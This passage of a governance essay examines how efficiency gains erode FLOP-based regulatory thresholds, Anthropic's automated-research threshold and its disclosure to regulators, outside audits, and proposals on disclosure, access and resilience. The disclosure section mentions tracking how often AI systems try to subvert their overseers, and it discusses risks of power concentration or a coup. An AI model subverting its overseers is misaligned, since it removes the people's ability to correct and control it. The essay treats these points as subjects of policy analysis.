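| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the threshold would reach 10^23 FLOP after three years. About 110 H100 chips running at 35% of their rated speed could do that much computation in a month, for about $240,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The law would then cover many small companies and university groups, most of them harmless. The decline might be slower for small training runs than the table suggests, because some efficiency gains work only at large scale.

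Extra inference weakens the thresholds further. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well under both thresholds, might match one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference. Efficiency gains can add to this effect, making training compute an even poorer guide to what a model can do.

Ord still advises against dropping the thresholds, because the most capable models will probably continue to be those that use the most compute, and a limit in FLOP is a clear line that exempts most developers. These are good reasons to use the thresholds to find the leaders, but they don't address followers who later reach the same capability with a hundredth of the compute, when a dangerous ability may be just as dangerous.

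One possible fix is a second, lower limit, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference, but this would complicate the law and make the limit less clear-cut. Another is to regulate models by what they can do in tests. European law already allows officials to classify a model by its capabilities, but Ord notes that California's does not. However, models are becoming too capable for the available benchmarks, and officials would have to decide how much inference to allow in each test.

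A developer could also avoid scrutiny by keeping a model to itself. According to Ord, a model used only inside the company that trained it would reach the European compute threshold, but the law requires oversight only once the model goes on the EU market. The models most relevant to a software explosion might never go on that market. Regulating companies instead of models would address this gap, and California's revenue test already does this in part. But rules that apply only to large companies would miss a small group that had copied or stolen an efficient method.

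### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a threshold for automated research that does not depend on FLOP. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that either of two developments would meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would normally take two.

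Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from hiring or buying chips would not count. It must also seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes the doubling or expects it.

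On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report assessed a single model while the statement to regulators concerned the direction of the company's research.

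Allowing forecasts makes sense, because benchmark scores show acceleration only after it has happened. By early November, Anthropic had acknowledged in its filings that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. As Zinner notes, Anthropic did not specify any future models in its filing, or say how large the expected acceleration would be or when it would come. The company also kept its forecasts out of METR's public assessment. METR had found it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

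Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under an earlier version of the policy, the company committed to pursuing certain public goals and said that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. Zinner lists several of its plans. Anthropic aims to record all critical AI development and have AI search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans stronger security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

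Competition helps explain that refusal. Mowshowitz takes the October filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company in that position has a strong reason to report honestly that it has reached a threshold and keep going anyway.

### Audits and disclosure

Outside auditors could check such statements. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadline is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before those standards exist.

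Anthropic redacted parts of METR's audit, but METR could still say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material and could freely state its main conclusions about risk. Readers learned that a well-informed outsider thought progress had doubled, but they could not check the reasoning. An auditor that sees everything and publishes only a conclusion is useful if people trust it, and trust is harder to earn when the company chooses the auditor and controls its access.

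Regular disclosure would depend less on one auditor's judgement. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track measures such as how many human researchers they have, how those researchers spend their time, how the company divides its compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. A company could report these figures without revealing how its methods work. Other measures concern control, such as how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and how often it tries to subvert its overseers. No single measure is enough, because a rise in AI's use for important decisions would be much more worrying if defects in AI-written research were also rising.

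The main objection is that figures showing how a company divides its compute could help rivals copy its strategy. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one developer's lead, which is what matters for concentration of power. If one developer's research became ten times as fast while four others' stayed the same, the average speed would rise only 2.8-fold. Governments would therefore need figures for each company, at least in private, and that information would give them more power.

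Any legal duty to report would also need a definition of AI-driven self-improvement, and Lorica argues that METR's findings make settling one more urgent. Deciding what counts takes a lot of judgement. Anthropic's rule, for example, requires the company to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

### Sharing access and building defences

Disclosure informs outsiders of a lead without reducing it. Wider access to the strongest models would reduce it, since other companies could use them in their own research and governments could see for themselves what the models can do. Wider access would also make it harder to carry out an attack or coup that depends on exclusive capabilities.

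Access can also make misuse easier, because the forum post's argument about small groups applies to every new user, and it lets rivals train on the model's outputs. A developer could limit both risks by giving access first to governments and defenders of important networks, but it would then be choosing who gets the advantage. Access is also worth less to people who can't afford to run the model. Ord notes that when performance depends on inference, richer users get better results from the same model, so even if a developer published the model's parameters for free, much of the advantage would stay with those who own the most chips.

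Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents. They call it the most neglected defence today and want it to become central, alongside work on making models safe. Resilience works even if a dangerous capability spreads to people beyond the reach of laws and audits. It also suits the pattern so far, in which followers catch up within months.

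If software progress became ten times as fast, society would have a tenth of the time to prepare for each new capability, and Chan and colleagues warn that institutions may not speed up along with AI. AI might help defensive tools improve faster, but safety is harder to measure than capability, so safety work may be harder to automate. Resilience also offers less protection against a single developer far ahead of everyone else. Hospitals and power companies can prepare for attacks that resemble known ones, but a developer with a 300-fold advantage in effective compute might have methods that no defender has seen.
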